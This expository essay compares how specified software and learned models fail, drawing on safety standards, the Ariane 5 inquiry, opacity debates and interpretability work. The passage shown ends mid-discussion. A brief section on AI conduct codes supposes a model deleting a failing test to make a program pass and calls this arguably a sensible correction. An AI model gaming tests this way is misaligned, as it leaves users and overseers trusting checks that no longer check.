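# Whether learned models and specified software differ in kind or degree in how they fail

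## Specified software, learned models and what it means to foresee a failure

Engineers build software components in two main ways. In the older way, they state what the component must do and then write instructions that do it. They build payroll systems, lift controllers and most of the code in a car this way. In the newer way, machine learning, they choose a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, collect examples of the behaviour they want, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers until the formula's outputs fit the examples. They build speech recognisers, image classifiers and chatbots this way.

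*Specified software* is any program whose instructions people or tools wrote to meet a stated requirement. A *learned model* is a component whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to examples, and the most common kind today is the neural network. According to *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023), developers encode the logic of an ordinary program directly, whereas a learned model acquires a function from data and then applies it to inputs that were not in the data.

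A common view holds that engineers can foresee the failures of specified software but not those of learned models. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), a study of the main safety standard for road-vehicle electronics, raises the concern that training uses only some of the inputs a component will receive on the road, which leaves its behaviour on the rest uncertain. Ordinary software also receives inputs that nobody has tested, so it is not obvious whether the two differ in kind or only in degree. The answer matters to anyone who approves components for cars, aircraft or hospitals.

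### From a requirement to a program

Emergency braking is a simple example. A car that travels at v metres per second and slows at a constant 6 metres per second squared (m/s²) stops after v²/(2·6) metres. It must brake whenever this stopping distance is at least d, the distance in metres to an obstacle. At 12 metres per second (about 43 km/h) the stopping distance is 144/12 = 12 metres, so the car must brake when the obstacle is 12 metres away or less. A programmer can write this requirement as one line of code: `if v*v / (2*6) >= d: brake`. The requirement is also a *specification*, a statement that settles whether an output is correct for any allowed input, which here is a speed and a distance.

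Real rules look much the same. UN Regulation 157, published by the United Nations commission UNECE, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. Such a system must avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in if the time left before a collision is more than v/(2·6) + 0.35 seconds, where v is now the difference in speed. Multiplying by v turns this time into a distance, the same v²/(2·6) plus 0.35v. For a difference of 12 metres per second, the distance is 16.2 metres. The duty applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

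### From examples to a neural network

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by an adjustable weight, then adds up the products and another adjustable number, called the bias. In the most common design, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the unit outputs the total if it is above zero and outputs zero otherwise. Engineers say the unit is on in the first case and off in the second. Suppose a unit receives a speed and a distance, with weights of 0.5 and −0.4 and a bias of −1. If the speed is 12 metres per second and the distance is 10 metres, the total is 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, so the unit is on and outputs 1. If the distance is 20 metres at the same speed, the total is 6 − 8 − 1 = −3, so the unit is off and outputs 0.

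The weights start out as random numbers. A training example pairs an input with the output that the engineers want. Suppose this unit should have output 1.5 for a speed of 12 metres per second and a distance of 10 metres. For each weight, the training procedure calculates which direction of change would shrink the error and how strongly, then moves the weight a small step in that direction. With a step size of 0.001, the weights become 0.506 and −0.395, the bias becomes −0.9995, and the output rises from 1 to about 1.12. In a full network, the same calculation runs back through all the layers and repeats over thousands or millions of examples until the error stops shrinking, without anyone writing v²/(2·6) into the network.

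Engineers keep some examples, the *test set*, out of training and count how often the finished network gets them wrong. This gives an estimate of the network's error rate in use. Salay and colleagues stress that the estimate comes with only a statistical guarantee, and that even a well-chosen training set may contain few of the dangerous cases, because these are often rare. They add that training again on the same examples can produce quite different weights.

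Networks for control tasks can be small. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on tools for verifying learned controllers, includes a cruise controller with five layers of 20 ReLU units each, or roughly 1,800 weights and biases. The controller takes the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car in front and the difference in speed, and outputs an acceleration command.

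### Faults and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out definitions that much of engineering still uses. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A *fault* is the cause, and it can lie dormant for years. Under these definitions, a system can fail either because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

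The braking program can fail in both ways. Suppose the programmer types 8 where the requirement has 6. At 12 metres per second the program now starts braking 144/16 = 9 metres from the obstacle instead of 12, and a car that can manage only 6 m/s² reaches the obstacle still moving at 6 metres per second. The fault is in the code from the first day, but no failure happens until something blocks the road. Now suppose the code is right and the road is wet, so that the car slows at only 3 m/s². It needs 24 metres to stop but starts braking at 12, so it hits the obstacle at about 8.5 metres per second. The program met the requirement, and the fault is in the requirement.

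A learned model can have a fault in its training examples (too few pictures of people at night, say), in the training procedure or in the arrangement of its layers. Salay and colleagues concluded that such faults are specific to machine learning but the resulting failures are not. In both learned models and specified software, a failure is usually a wrong output for some input.

### Why engineers call software failures systematic

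Hardware breaks because it degrades. A relay corrodes or a bearing wears, and two identical parts under the same load fail at different times. IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, calls these failures random. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, quotes the standard's reasoning that equipment with many parts breaks down at predictable rates but at unpredictable times.

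Software does not wear out. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines the term as a failure that "consistently occurs under particular conditions of handling, storage or use". A companion entry, Electropedia's *software failure* (2015), adds that a software failure will recur until someone removes the fault. The program with the mistyped 8 will fail to brake at 12 metres per second and 11 metres every time, in every car that runs the same code. Even failures that look random can be systematic. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, cites the race condition, in which two strands of a program wrongly use the same stored value at the same time. The failure seems to come and go because it depends on tiny differences in timing.

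Pai (2025) argues in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a learned model also fails systematically once training has stopped. Its weights no longer change, so an identical input always produces an identical output, right or wrong. Khlaaf instead writes of the "non-deterministic behavior" of such models. The two views differ less than they seem to, because chatbots' answers to the same question can vary when they pick each word using a random draw, as they usually do. Engineers can switch the draw off, and an ordinary program that made random draws would vary in the same way.

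Crash tests show that a system that has to recognise people can fail repeatedly under the same condition. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, drove three 2023 cars at an adult-sized dummy at 25 mph (40 km/h) in the dark. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, 2025) reports that when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow at any of the three levels of lighting tested, from none to the recommended amount. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. The institute did not establish why the other two cars did not slow, or whether their detectors were learned models.

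Repeatable failures can still be unforeseen, and IEC 61508 is more pessimistic about foreseeing software failures than the common view. In a passage that Ladkin quotes, it says that engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy but not the rate of systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. By that standard, specified software is already unpredictable, since its failures are systematic.

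Part of the difficulty is that "foreseeing" a failure can mean knowing which conditions cause it or knowing only how often it will happen. Pai's definition of failure probability connects the two by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs on which the model gives a wrong output. If one input in a thousand in use falls in the range that a component handles wrongly, the component fails one time in a thousand, although nothing inside it is random. Engineers call the frequencies of the different kinds of input the *operational profile*.

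### Difference in kind and difference in degree

Engineers foresee failures by methods such as reading the code, running tests or proving a property mathematically. These methods can be used to make the common view precise. Specified software and learned models differ *in kind* if some method of foreseeing failures works on one but cannot work on the other, however much effort is spent. They differ *in degree* if the same method works on both, but with different effort or to a different extent.

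The word "impossible" needs care, because a method can be possible in principle but hopeless in practice. The simplest method is to try every input and compare the output with the specification. If speed and distance each reach the braking component as a 16-bit number, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, and a computer that tries a million a second finishes in 72 minutes. If they arrive as 32-bit numbers, the same computer needs more than half a million years. The method is still possible in principle because the number of inputs is finite, but nobody will ever complete it. The calculation is the same whether the component is one line of code or a network of 100 units. A difference in kind has to be a difference in principle, though a difference in degree can still decide whether a component is fit to use.

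### Separating the component from the task

People often illustrate the common view by comparing a tax program with an image classifier. Tax law fixes the right amount for most returns, while nobody has written down which patterns of pixels count as a cat. The tax program therefore differs from the classifier both in being written by hand and in doing a job that people can specify. If its failures are easier to foresee, the comparison cannot show which difference is responsible.

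The pairing reflects how engineers choose their tools. Salay and colleagues recommended that the car industry's standard could require conventional programming for any function that can be fully specified, and that engineers should use machine learning for functions that depend on perception. They suggest that recognising a pedestrian may be impossible to specify fully. A rule can capture part of the category, such as their suggestion that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, but the rest has to be learned from examples. UNECE's Regulation 157 contains both sorts of task. It expresses the cut-in manoeuvre as a formula, but defines the pedestrian target for its track tests only as "a soft target that represents a pedestrian", and refers to an ISO standard for the dummy's properties.

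Components of either type can do either sort of task, however. The cruise controller in *Closing the Loop* is a learned model, but people can specify its job. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) states the full requirement for this benchmark. When the car in front brakes, the gap must be at least 10 metres plus 1.4 times the following car's speed at every step over the next five seconds. At 30 metres per second, that is 52 metres.

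*Shape-based Pedestrian Detection* (Broggi, Bertozzi and colleagues, 2000) describes the opposite case, a hand-written program that recognises pedestrians for an experimental self-driving car called ARGO. The program finds vertical edges in a grey image of 256 by 288 pixels and looks for places where the edges are symmetrical about a vertical line. It discards areas that are too uniform, searches for a head using a head-and-shoulders template in three sizes, and keeps candidates whose height and proportions suit a standing person. It needs the whole person in view, between 10 and 40 metres away. In one published image it found the symmetry correctly but then discarded the candidate as too uniform, so it missed the person while following its instructions. The paper cites three systems that other researchers had trained on examples to do the same job.

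| | Task that people can specify: braking in time | Task that people cannot fully specify: recognising a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written component | The one-line rule: brake when v²/(2·6) is at least d | The symmetry and head-shape program of Broggi and colleagues |
| Learned component | The 100-unit cruise controller of *Closing the Loop*, with the gap rule of *Polyhedral Enclosures* | A neural network trained on labelled street images |

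Reading down a column keeps the task the same and changes the component, and reading along a row does the reverse. The tax program and the image classifier differ in both task and component, so comparing them settles little. The difficulty of testing every input, for example, can depend on the task. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, the number of possible images for the ARGO program has more than 177,000 digits, and it would be the same for a neural network that took those images.

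The rows overlap slightly. Broggi and colleagues set several of their program's coefficients and limits by experiment and made the head template from features common to many sample human shapes. They therefore fitted some of the program's numbers to examples, although people chose every step that uses them.

Size also confuses the comparison. The braking rule is one line long, while large neural networks have billions of weights. Comparing the 100-unit cruise controller with an operating system of many millions of lines would bias the comparison the other way. A fair test needs components of similar size, or at least an account of how the difficulty of each method grows with size.

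People who believe in a difference in kind usually rest their case on five features:

- Specified software comes with a statement of which outputs are correct, while a learned model comes only with examples.
- People can read a program's logic, while a network's weights do not let them follow why it produced an output, a condition that engineers call opacity.
- A program handles a limited number of discrete cases, while a network takes inputs that vary continuously, so that between any two tested inputs there are always others.
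- Engineers can test a program's parts one at a time and combine the results into a judgement about the whole, while they can test a network only as a single piece.
- A program has definite paths, meaning sequences of branches from input to output, which a tester can trace one by one, while a network offers no such routes to follow.

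## Stating in advance what counts as a failure

To foresee a component's failures, an engineer first has to know which outputs would count as failures. The requirement for emergency braking determines this for every speed and distance, including untested ones. Before the program exists, the engineer can calculate that the stopping distance at 20 metres per second is 400/12, or about 33 metres, so a program that does not brake 30 metres from an obstacle would be wrong.

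### What a specification settles

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, a study of the car-safety standard ISO 26262, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) express a specification as a precondition, which describes the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which describes how the output must relate to the input. A function F meets the specification if, for every input I that satisfies the precondition, the pair (I, F(I)) satisfies the postcondition. In the braking example, the precondition is that speed and distance are not negative, and the postcondition is that the output is "brake" exactly when v²/12 is at least d. Because the postcondition must hold for every allowed input, a specification can cover infinitely many cases, whereas a list of examples covers only the cases listed.

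Salay and Czarnecki call a specification complete if it allows exactly one output for each allowed input, and partial if it sometimes allows several. The braking rule is complete. The gap rule for the learned cruise controller is partial, because many different acceleration commands keep the car at least 52 metres back at 30 metres per second. It still makes clear what counts as a failure, since a command is acceptable if and only if it keeps the gap. The rule that a pedestrian must be less than eight feet tall is also partial, but it allows wrong outputs, such as labelling a short signpost as a pedestrian. A partial rule is good enough for foreseeing failures only if every output it allows is right.

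A specification also helps engineers decide which part of a system is at fault. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, an essay on building systems from learned parts, give the example of a tax program whose three parts calculate a person's income, calculate the deductions and write the return. If the deduction is a tenth of income and the income part reports 40,000 instead of 50,000, the deductions part calculates 4,000 when the taxpayer should get 5,000. The return is wrong, but the deductions part gave the right answer for its input, so the fault is in the income part. Engineers can reason this way only because they know what each part should do with each input.

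### Why nobody can fully specify a pedestrian

Under ISO 26262, engineers list the hazards (such as following another car too closely), set a safety goal for each, and refine the goals step by step into requirements for individual software components. At each step they check the new requirements against the previous ones. The result is a *safety case*, a documented argument that lets an assessor trace any piece of software back to the hazard it guards against. According to Salay and Czarnecki, this process assumes that engineers can state each component's safety requirements completely. Aerospace engineers make the same assumption.

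The assumption fails when a car has to recognise categories that people learn from experience. Salay and Czarnecki try to write rules for the category "pedestrian". Under one rule, an object is a pedestrian if it has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, and is standing up. This covers many pedestrians but leaves out a person in a wheelchair or someone whose head is hidden behind another object. Another rule is that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall. This is true of almost every pedestrian, but also of dogs and litter bins. Together, the two rules leave a large group of objects undecided.

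Even the rule about arms and legs is hard to apply. A programmer can write it in formal logic, but a camera produces only pixel values, and no rule settles which pixels make up a leg. Salay and Czarnecki call this the *grounding problem*. The definition replaces one concept that nobody can specify with four others. They suggest describing the body as a wire frame of connected parts and checking whether an image fits the frame. But engineers fit such frames partly to examples, so the specification would itself be partly learned.

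Salay and Czarnecki also argue that the training examples cannot take the place of a specification. The examples leave out many inputs, the model can fit their accidental details, and conditions on the road can change after training ends. Good results on the training examples do not count as a check, because the training procedure adjusted the weights until the outputs matched those examples.

To estimate how much the lack of a specification limits verification (checking a design or program against its requirements) and testing, Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the methods that ISO 26262 recommends for each. They calculated the share of methods an engineer could still use, giving a highly recommended method twice the weight of a recommended one, and averaged the results over the standard's four levels of risk. Without a specification, 50% of the weighted verification methods and 52% of the testing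 methods remain usable. With a specification but an implementation that people cannot interpret, 97% of the testing methods but only 26% of the verification methods remain usable. The scores do not measure how many failures each method would catch, so they do not show that half of all failures would go unnoticed without a specification. The first pair of scores also assumes that there is no specification at all, although engineers can often write a partial one.

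The figures of 50% and 52% apply to a component whose logic people *can* read, such as the hand-written pedestrian program of Broggi and colleagues. People wrote every step of that program, but nobody could specify its task, so it would lose the same half of the methods. The loss comes from the task, and it affects a learned model only when the model's task is also one that nobody can specify.

### Wrong outputs that engineers expect

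Another argument for a difference in kind is that engineers respond differently to wrong outputs from specified software and from learned models. Kästner and colleagues write that a tax program has a bug if it gets one valid return wrong, and that nobody would accept a program that was right for only 98% of users. Engineers expect a learned model to be wrong on some inputs, so they ask how well it fits its purpose overall. They may be happy with 30% correct answers on a hard problem, and regard 99% as acceptable but not impressive on another.

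This describes normal practice well, but the practice again depends on the task. If the learned cruise controller lets the gap shrink to 45 metres at 30 metres per second, it has broken its rule, however well it performs on average over other journeys. But nobody would expect a hand-written pedestrian detector to find every person in every image. Salay and Czarnecki point out that ordinary programs also have an error rate, because they contain bugs. ISO 26262 sets out rigorous development practices to reduce this rate and does not focus on measuring it.

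Recognising pedestrians is a halfway case, because people can usually tell whether a picture shows a pedestrian even though they cannot write a general rule for doing so. Their judgements are enough to count a model's errors on a test set, but unlike a specification, they do not determine the right answer for pictures nobody has looked at. Kästner and colleagues note that for some tasks, such as captioning a photograph, people may not agree on whether even a single output is correct.

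### How ordinary software manages with poor specifications

Despite these contrasts, Kästner and colleagues conclude that the problems are "not fundamentally new". Software engineers almost never see the formal specifications that textbooks describe. Most specifications are ordinary prose, such as a software library's documentation. Many cover only part of a program's behaviour and omit side effects or limits on resources such as memory. Some systems have no written specification, but engineers still build, combine and repair them.

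Developers of learned models also know what a model is for, and they can sometimes state a required property exactly. Salay and Czarnecki give the example that if a model finds a pedestrian in an image, it should still find one after the whole image is shifted one pixel to the right. In symbols, F(g(I)) = F(I), where F is the model, I is the image and g is the shift. This rule avoids the grounding problem because it refers only to pixels, so an engineer can check it on any image without knowing whether a pedestrian is there. But a program that answers "no pedestrian" to every image also passes the check. Rules like this can expose some failures but cannot show that there are no others.

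Engineers can also specify how often a model may be wrong. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, propose that developers write down the conditions of use before collecting test data to match. In their example, 40% of the test data come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. The model must recognise 90% of pedestrians by day and 85% by night, and may mistake the rest for vehicles. If pedestrians are spread across these conditions in the same proportions as the test data, the model is allowed to miss 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 15% = 12% of them.

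Such a requirement settles whether a model passes, but not whether any single output is correct. Two models could each miss 12 pedestrians in 100 without missing the same ones. The requirement limits how often failures happen but doesn't specify which conditions cause them. It also depends on the test data still resembling real use, and Kuwajima and colleagues warn that real conditions tend to drift. Engineers still need a way to decide whether the list of conditions is complete. Kuwajima and colleagues mention a catalogue of 1,469 computer vision hazards that other researchers compiled by hand, and suggest that covering all of them could be one measure of completeness.

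### Supplying a specification on demand

Kästner and colleagues argue that ordinary software still has an advantage because engineers can "in principle" provide a specification when they need one, even if nobody has written it yet. They can then use it to assign blame or renegotiate it with the component's users. Kästner and colleagues see no such specification for learned models. If engineers could always provide a specification for ordinary software and never for learned models, the difference would be one of kind. The table in the previous section offers a way to test their claim because it separates the type of component from the type of task.

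When people can specify a task, engineers can write a specification for either type of component. The braking program has its one-line rule, and the learned cruise controller has its gap rule. How the controller got its weights does not affect whether a gap of 45 metres is too short.

Engineers cannot write a complete specification for recognising pedestrians, for either a learned model or a hand-written program. The programmers of the ARGO car's hand-written program could list its steps, but that would describe what the program does, and it followed those steps in the image where it missed the person. To specify what it should have done, they would have to say which arrangements of pixels are people, and they are no better able to do that than the developers of a neural network.

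The hand-written ARGO program has one advantage on the same task, which is that it has a design specification. Kuwajima and colleagues distinguish a design specification, which states how a component is to work, from a requirements specification, which states what it must achieve. ARGO's programmers can therefore point to the uniformity check as the step that discarded the person. A neural network has no design specification for its weights on any task, because training sets them. Kuwajima and colleagues call this limitation unavoidable. It makes a network harder to read and repair, but it does not affect whether people can say in advance which outputs would be failures.

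Engineers can sometimes avoid the difficulty by changing the task. Salay and Czarnecki compare a requirement to detect all pedestrians within 10 metres with one to detect obstacles within 10 metres. Engineers can specify the obstacle requirement precisely and meet it with radar, laser sensors and conventional programming. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids all pedestrians. However, the car may brake for things it could safely drive over. Detecting obstacles is also not enough if the car must hit one of two obstacles and needs to know which one is a person.

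Salay and colleagues advise programming whatever engineers can fully specify. A company that followed this advice would use learned models only for tasks that engineers can't fully specify. The failures of its learned models would then look harder to foresee than those of its programs, even if learning itself made them no harder to foresee.

### Ariane 5

A specification helps engineers foresee failures only if it describes the conditions the component will meet. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The European and French space agencies appointed an inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, which set out the causes in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

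The rocket had two inertial reference units, which measured its orientation and movement. The main computer used their data to steer by swivelling the engine nozzles. The units had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the main computer would switch to the other if the active one failed. The software was practically the same as on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

Part of this software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. Its results were meaningless after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. It did so because, more than ten years earlier, engineers had wanted to be able to hold a countdown in its last seconds and restart it without realigning the sensors, which takes 45 minutes or more. Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would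 have common software.

The software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit whole number. The 16-bit format cannot hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value never came near that limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. At 36.7 seconds the value was too large to convert, and the computer in the backup unit shut down. The active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to.

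The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the computer swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, aerodynamic forces tore the boosters from the main stage, and the self-destruct system went off as designed.

This sequence followed from decisions that people had made and agreed on. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause a conversion error. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They believed these three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, but they were wrong about the horizontal value. The project partners also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification.

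The same specification required the processor to shut down after any error of this type. Its designers were planning for random hardware breakdowns. Switching to a spare makes sense when one part wears out before the other, but it does not help when both units run the same faulty software. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it".

The shutdown followed the specification and led to the loss of the rocket. Avižienis and colleagues describe this type of failure, in which the specification does not adequately state what the system is for. But the Board blamed design errors as well as specification errors, and the unprotected conversion was a poor choice whatever the specification required.

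Testing did not reveal the fault because the specification did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory, so nobody tested the units on it. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the units with software that imitated them. The Board judged that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. After the accident, engineers ran the units' software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure.

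The accident resembles a common failure of learned models, in which a component receives inputs outside the range its developers had in mind. But the Ariane engineers could have predicted their failure by calculation, because they knew the limit of a 16-bit number and the planned trajectory. A pedestrian detector, whether hand-written or learned, has no single limit like this to check. The Board investigated only one accident, so its report doesn't show how often faulty requirements cause software accidents. It does show that a wrong specification can remain in a project whose engineering and documentation the investigators praised.

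### Written rules for the behaviour of AI models

Developers of large AI models now publish documents that set out how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of its own, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Microsoft AI, 2026), and asked for public comment. The draft is 37 pages long and is about keeping people in control of AI, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models in an interview for *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026).

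*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports some of the draft's rules. Human control ranks above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. At the time of the report, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it planned to use a revised version to guide its model development from 2027.

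The shutdown rule is close to a specification, since a model either stops on command or does not. The rule against workarounds is much vaguer. If a user asks a model to make a program pass all its tests, and the model deletes a test that contains a mistake, some people would call this a workaround and others a sensible correction. Ranking human control first helps when it clearly conflicts with finishing the task, but someone still has to judge whether the two conflict.

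Salay and Czarnecki require a specification to cover a large set of cases and to have a formally defined meaning. Microsoft's rules cover very many cases, but "work around" has no formal definition, so the grounding problem arises for these words as it did for body parts. The rules are therefore partial specifications at best. They are no vaguer than much of the prose that ordinary programmers work from, which supports Kästner and colleagues' view that the problem is old.

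Programmers and model developers use prose specifications differently. A programmer who finds a requirement vague can ask what it means and then write a definite instruction. Developers of a learned model use the specification to choose training examples or to grade the model's answers, and the resulting weights may not follow it on inputs unlike those in training. Publishing the specification still gives users a standard for judging outputs and lets them argue for different wording.

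An assistant programmed by hand to answer questions on every subject would need the same sort of prose rules as a learned model, and they would be no more precise, because nobody can state in advance the correct reply to everything a person might type.

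## Reading the program or the weights

Once people have settled which outputs count as failures, an engineer can look for the inputs that cause them by reading the component. The braking program with the mistyped 8 has v²/16 where the requirement has v²/12, so it fails whenever the distance is more than v²/16 and no more than v²/12. The engineer finds this whole *failure region*, the connected set of inputs on which the component fails, by reading one line of the program without running it.

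An engineer can read a single unit of a neural network in the same way. After its training step, the example unit had weights of 0.506 for speed and −0.395 for distance, and a bias of −0.9995. At 12 metres per second, its total is above zero when the distance is less than about 12.8 metres. This calculation is exact, but it only predicts when one unit switches on. In a network of 100 units, the engineer would have to work out what the other 99 do with that output, and none of them has a name or a comment.

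Computer scientists complained about opacity in ordinary programs long before neural networks came into wide use, though people commonly think of it as a feature of learned models.

### Programs that nobody understands

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, devoted a chapter of a 1976 book to incomprehensible programs. He observed that teams build large systems over many years, and that most of the original programmers have moved on by the time a system comes into use. After that, no single person or small team understands the whole system. Later programmers still have to change it, and each change they make without understanding the whole makes it harder to understand. Weizenbaum worried that organisations were relying on decisions that nobody could explain.

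He showed that people do not understand such programs, which is weaker than showing that they cannot. Each instruction in an old program still has a defined effect, and the text keeps the names and divisions that its programmers gave it, so a new team with enough time could work out what the program does.

In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as *epistemically opaque* to a person who does not know everything about it that matters for judging its result, and as *essentially* opaque if no human could ever know all of this. He had scientific simulations in mind. A person checking one step per second would need almost 32 years to check a single run of a billion steps.

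Opacity involves more than whether people can check the steps, since a neural network's steps can be easier to check than an ordinary program's. The cruise controller in *Closing the Loop* has roughly 1,800 weights and biases, so a person could check all the arithmetic behind one acceleration command in about an hour, but they still wouldn't know which inputs make the gap too short. To foresee failures, an engineer needs a general statement of what the component does over many inputs, such as v²/16 for the faulty braking program. Humphreys's definition of opacity leaves open which facts matter for judging a result, and much of the later dispute is about that question.

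Julian Newman argued in 2016 that scientific simulations become opaque because of poor engineering practice rather than human limits. Software engineers divide a program into modules, write down what each module must do and test it against that description, so nobody has to keep every step in mind. Newman argued that scientists who skip this work build up technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save time now but make later changes harder. His remedy depends on the modules staying separate through years of changes, and in many large programs they do not. It also has no direct counterpart in a neural network, because training determines what each unit does.

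In 2018 the computer scientist Joshua Kroll called inscrutability a fallacy. Kroll argued that people build every software system for a purpose, choose its assumptions and decide that it is fit for use, so someone can always examine its design and goals and compare its inputs with its outputs. When outsiders cannot do this, it is often because the system's owners keep them out. The argument applies to learned models too, since a developer can publish the training examples, the intended use and the measured error rate. But this information mostly helps people predict how often a model will fail, not which inputs it will fail on.

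### Whether training adds a new kind of opacity

Weizenbaum, Humphreys and Newman wrote about programs whose steps people had designed. In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke (2019) asked whether learned models are opaque for a different reason than such programs. They compared simulations with neural networks in particle physics, where researchers use both.

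At ATLAS, an experiment at the European laboratory CERN, physicists simulate a proton collision in stages: the collision itself, the shower of particles that follows, the formation and decay of larger particles, and the passage of the surviving particles through the detector. They built each stage from theory or measured data, so the simulation's opacity comes from the complexity of the whole, whereas a neural network is opaque because a training procedure sets its weights.

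Boge and Grünke conclude that the opacity of simulations and the opacity of neural networks have significantly different origins, and that researchers need different ways to overcome them. Researchers study how a simulation's models relate to each other, and how a network learns. But Boge and Grünke also argue that researchers can overcome both kinds of opacity to some extent, and that both are continuous with the opacity of science done without computers. They therefore identify a different cause of opacity in learned models, but don't show that anything about these models is impossible to understand.

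Their introductory example is a network that calculates "exclusive or", a function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network needs only two ReLU units. The first outputs x₁ + x₂. The second outputs x₁ + x₂ − 1 if that is above zero, and zero otherwise. The network subtracts twice the second unit's output from the first's. For inputs 1 and 0 this gives 1 − 0 = 1, for 1 and 1 it gives 2 − 2 = 0, and for 0 and 0 it gives 0. Anyone can read this network completely. The first unit counts the inputs that are on, the second detects when both are on, and the subtraction cancels the count in that case.

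But nobody has to assign the units those jobs. Training could give them to the units in the opposite order, or double a unit's weights and bias and halve the weight on its output, without changing any answer. A layer of 20 units, like those in the cruise controller, can be arranged in about 2.4 billion billion orders without changing the function it calculates. The position and size of a single weight therefore mean little until someone works out how the weights fit together.

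Some philosophers conclude from this that networks are opaque in a way that simulations are not. In a physicist's equation for a weight bouncing on a spring, each symbol stands for something, such as friction or the frequency of the bounce. A network's designers decide only what the inputs and outputs mean, and training adjusts the weights. Someone can therefore understand exactly how training changes the weights without knowing which patterns the trained network responds to. On this view, simulations don't have this problem because their builders decided what the parts mean.

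The argument's weak point is the assumption that if the designers gave the weights no meaning, nobody could find any in them. Researchers have matched some units in image networks with particular edges and colours. Defenders reply that such meanings belong to a new model that the researchers build, not to the network. This reply matters little to an engineer trying to foresee failures, because an explanation that correctly predicts a network's outputs is useful wherever its concepts came from.

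Another way to settle the question is to ask which property of a network causes the opacity. Philosophers and computer scientists have blamed five:

- the number of weights
- the use of continuous values
- the bends that units such as the ReLU introduce
- the lack of any assigned meaning for the weights
- training on small batches of examples in a particular order

To test whether a property makes models unreadable, one can add it to a readable model, such as a short flowchart of yes-or-no questions. A flowchart that asks whether a person is taller than five feet uses a continuous value and stays readable. The ReLU's bend is also familiar, because a simple income tax has one where people go from paying nothing below a threshold to paying a fixed rate above it. Size makes a model unreadable. It is easy to explain how a model rates a film review with eight positive words and four negative ones,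 but nobody can keep thousands of words and their weights in mind. Training order instead makes it hard to explain how the weights came about, because the same examples in a different order can produce different weights.

If people can't follow a model's outputs because of its size, large programs are opaque for the same reason, and the two differ in degree. But the test adds one property at a time, so it can miss properties that do little harm alone but together make a model hard to read. The cruise controller suggests this happens. Programmers routinely read programs of 1,800 lines, but reading 1,800 weights in order gives no general rule for when the car will brake. Most lines in a well-written program depend on only a few others, while each unit in the controller's later layers depends on all 20 units in the layer before.

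Other philosophers argue that transparency depends on what people want from a model. In 1950 the economist Bill Phillips described a machine in which water flowed through tubes and valves to represent money moving through an economy. A viewer could see the economic relationships without studying the plumbing. Similarly, these philosophers argue, people may not need to follow the arithmetic in a digital model if they can grasp the parts that matter for their purpose. This argument helps least when the purpose is to foresee failures, because a change to almost any weight could change the output for some input. An engineer who must rule out failures therefore has to treat almost all the weights as relevant.

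### How much of a network researchers can read

Interpretability research tests these arguments in practice by trying to find out how networks produce their outputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answered particular prompts. A single unit in a language model often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute for part of the model. The substitute has 30 million *features*, artificial units that often respond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas or a capital city. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how features influenced one another and removed the minor ones.

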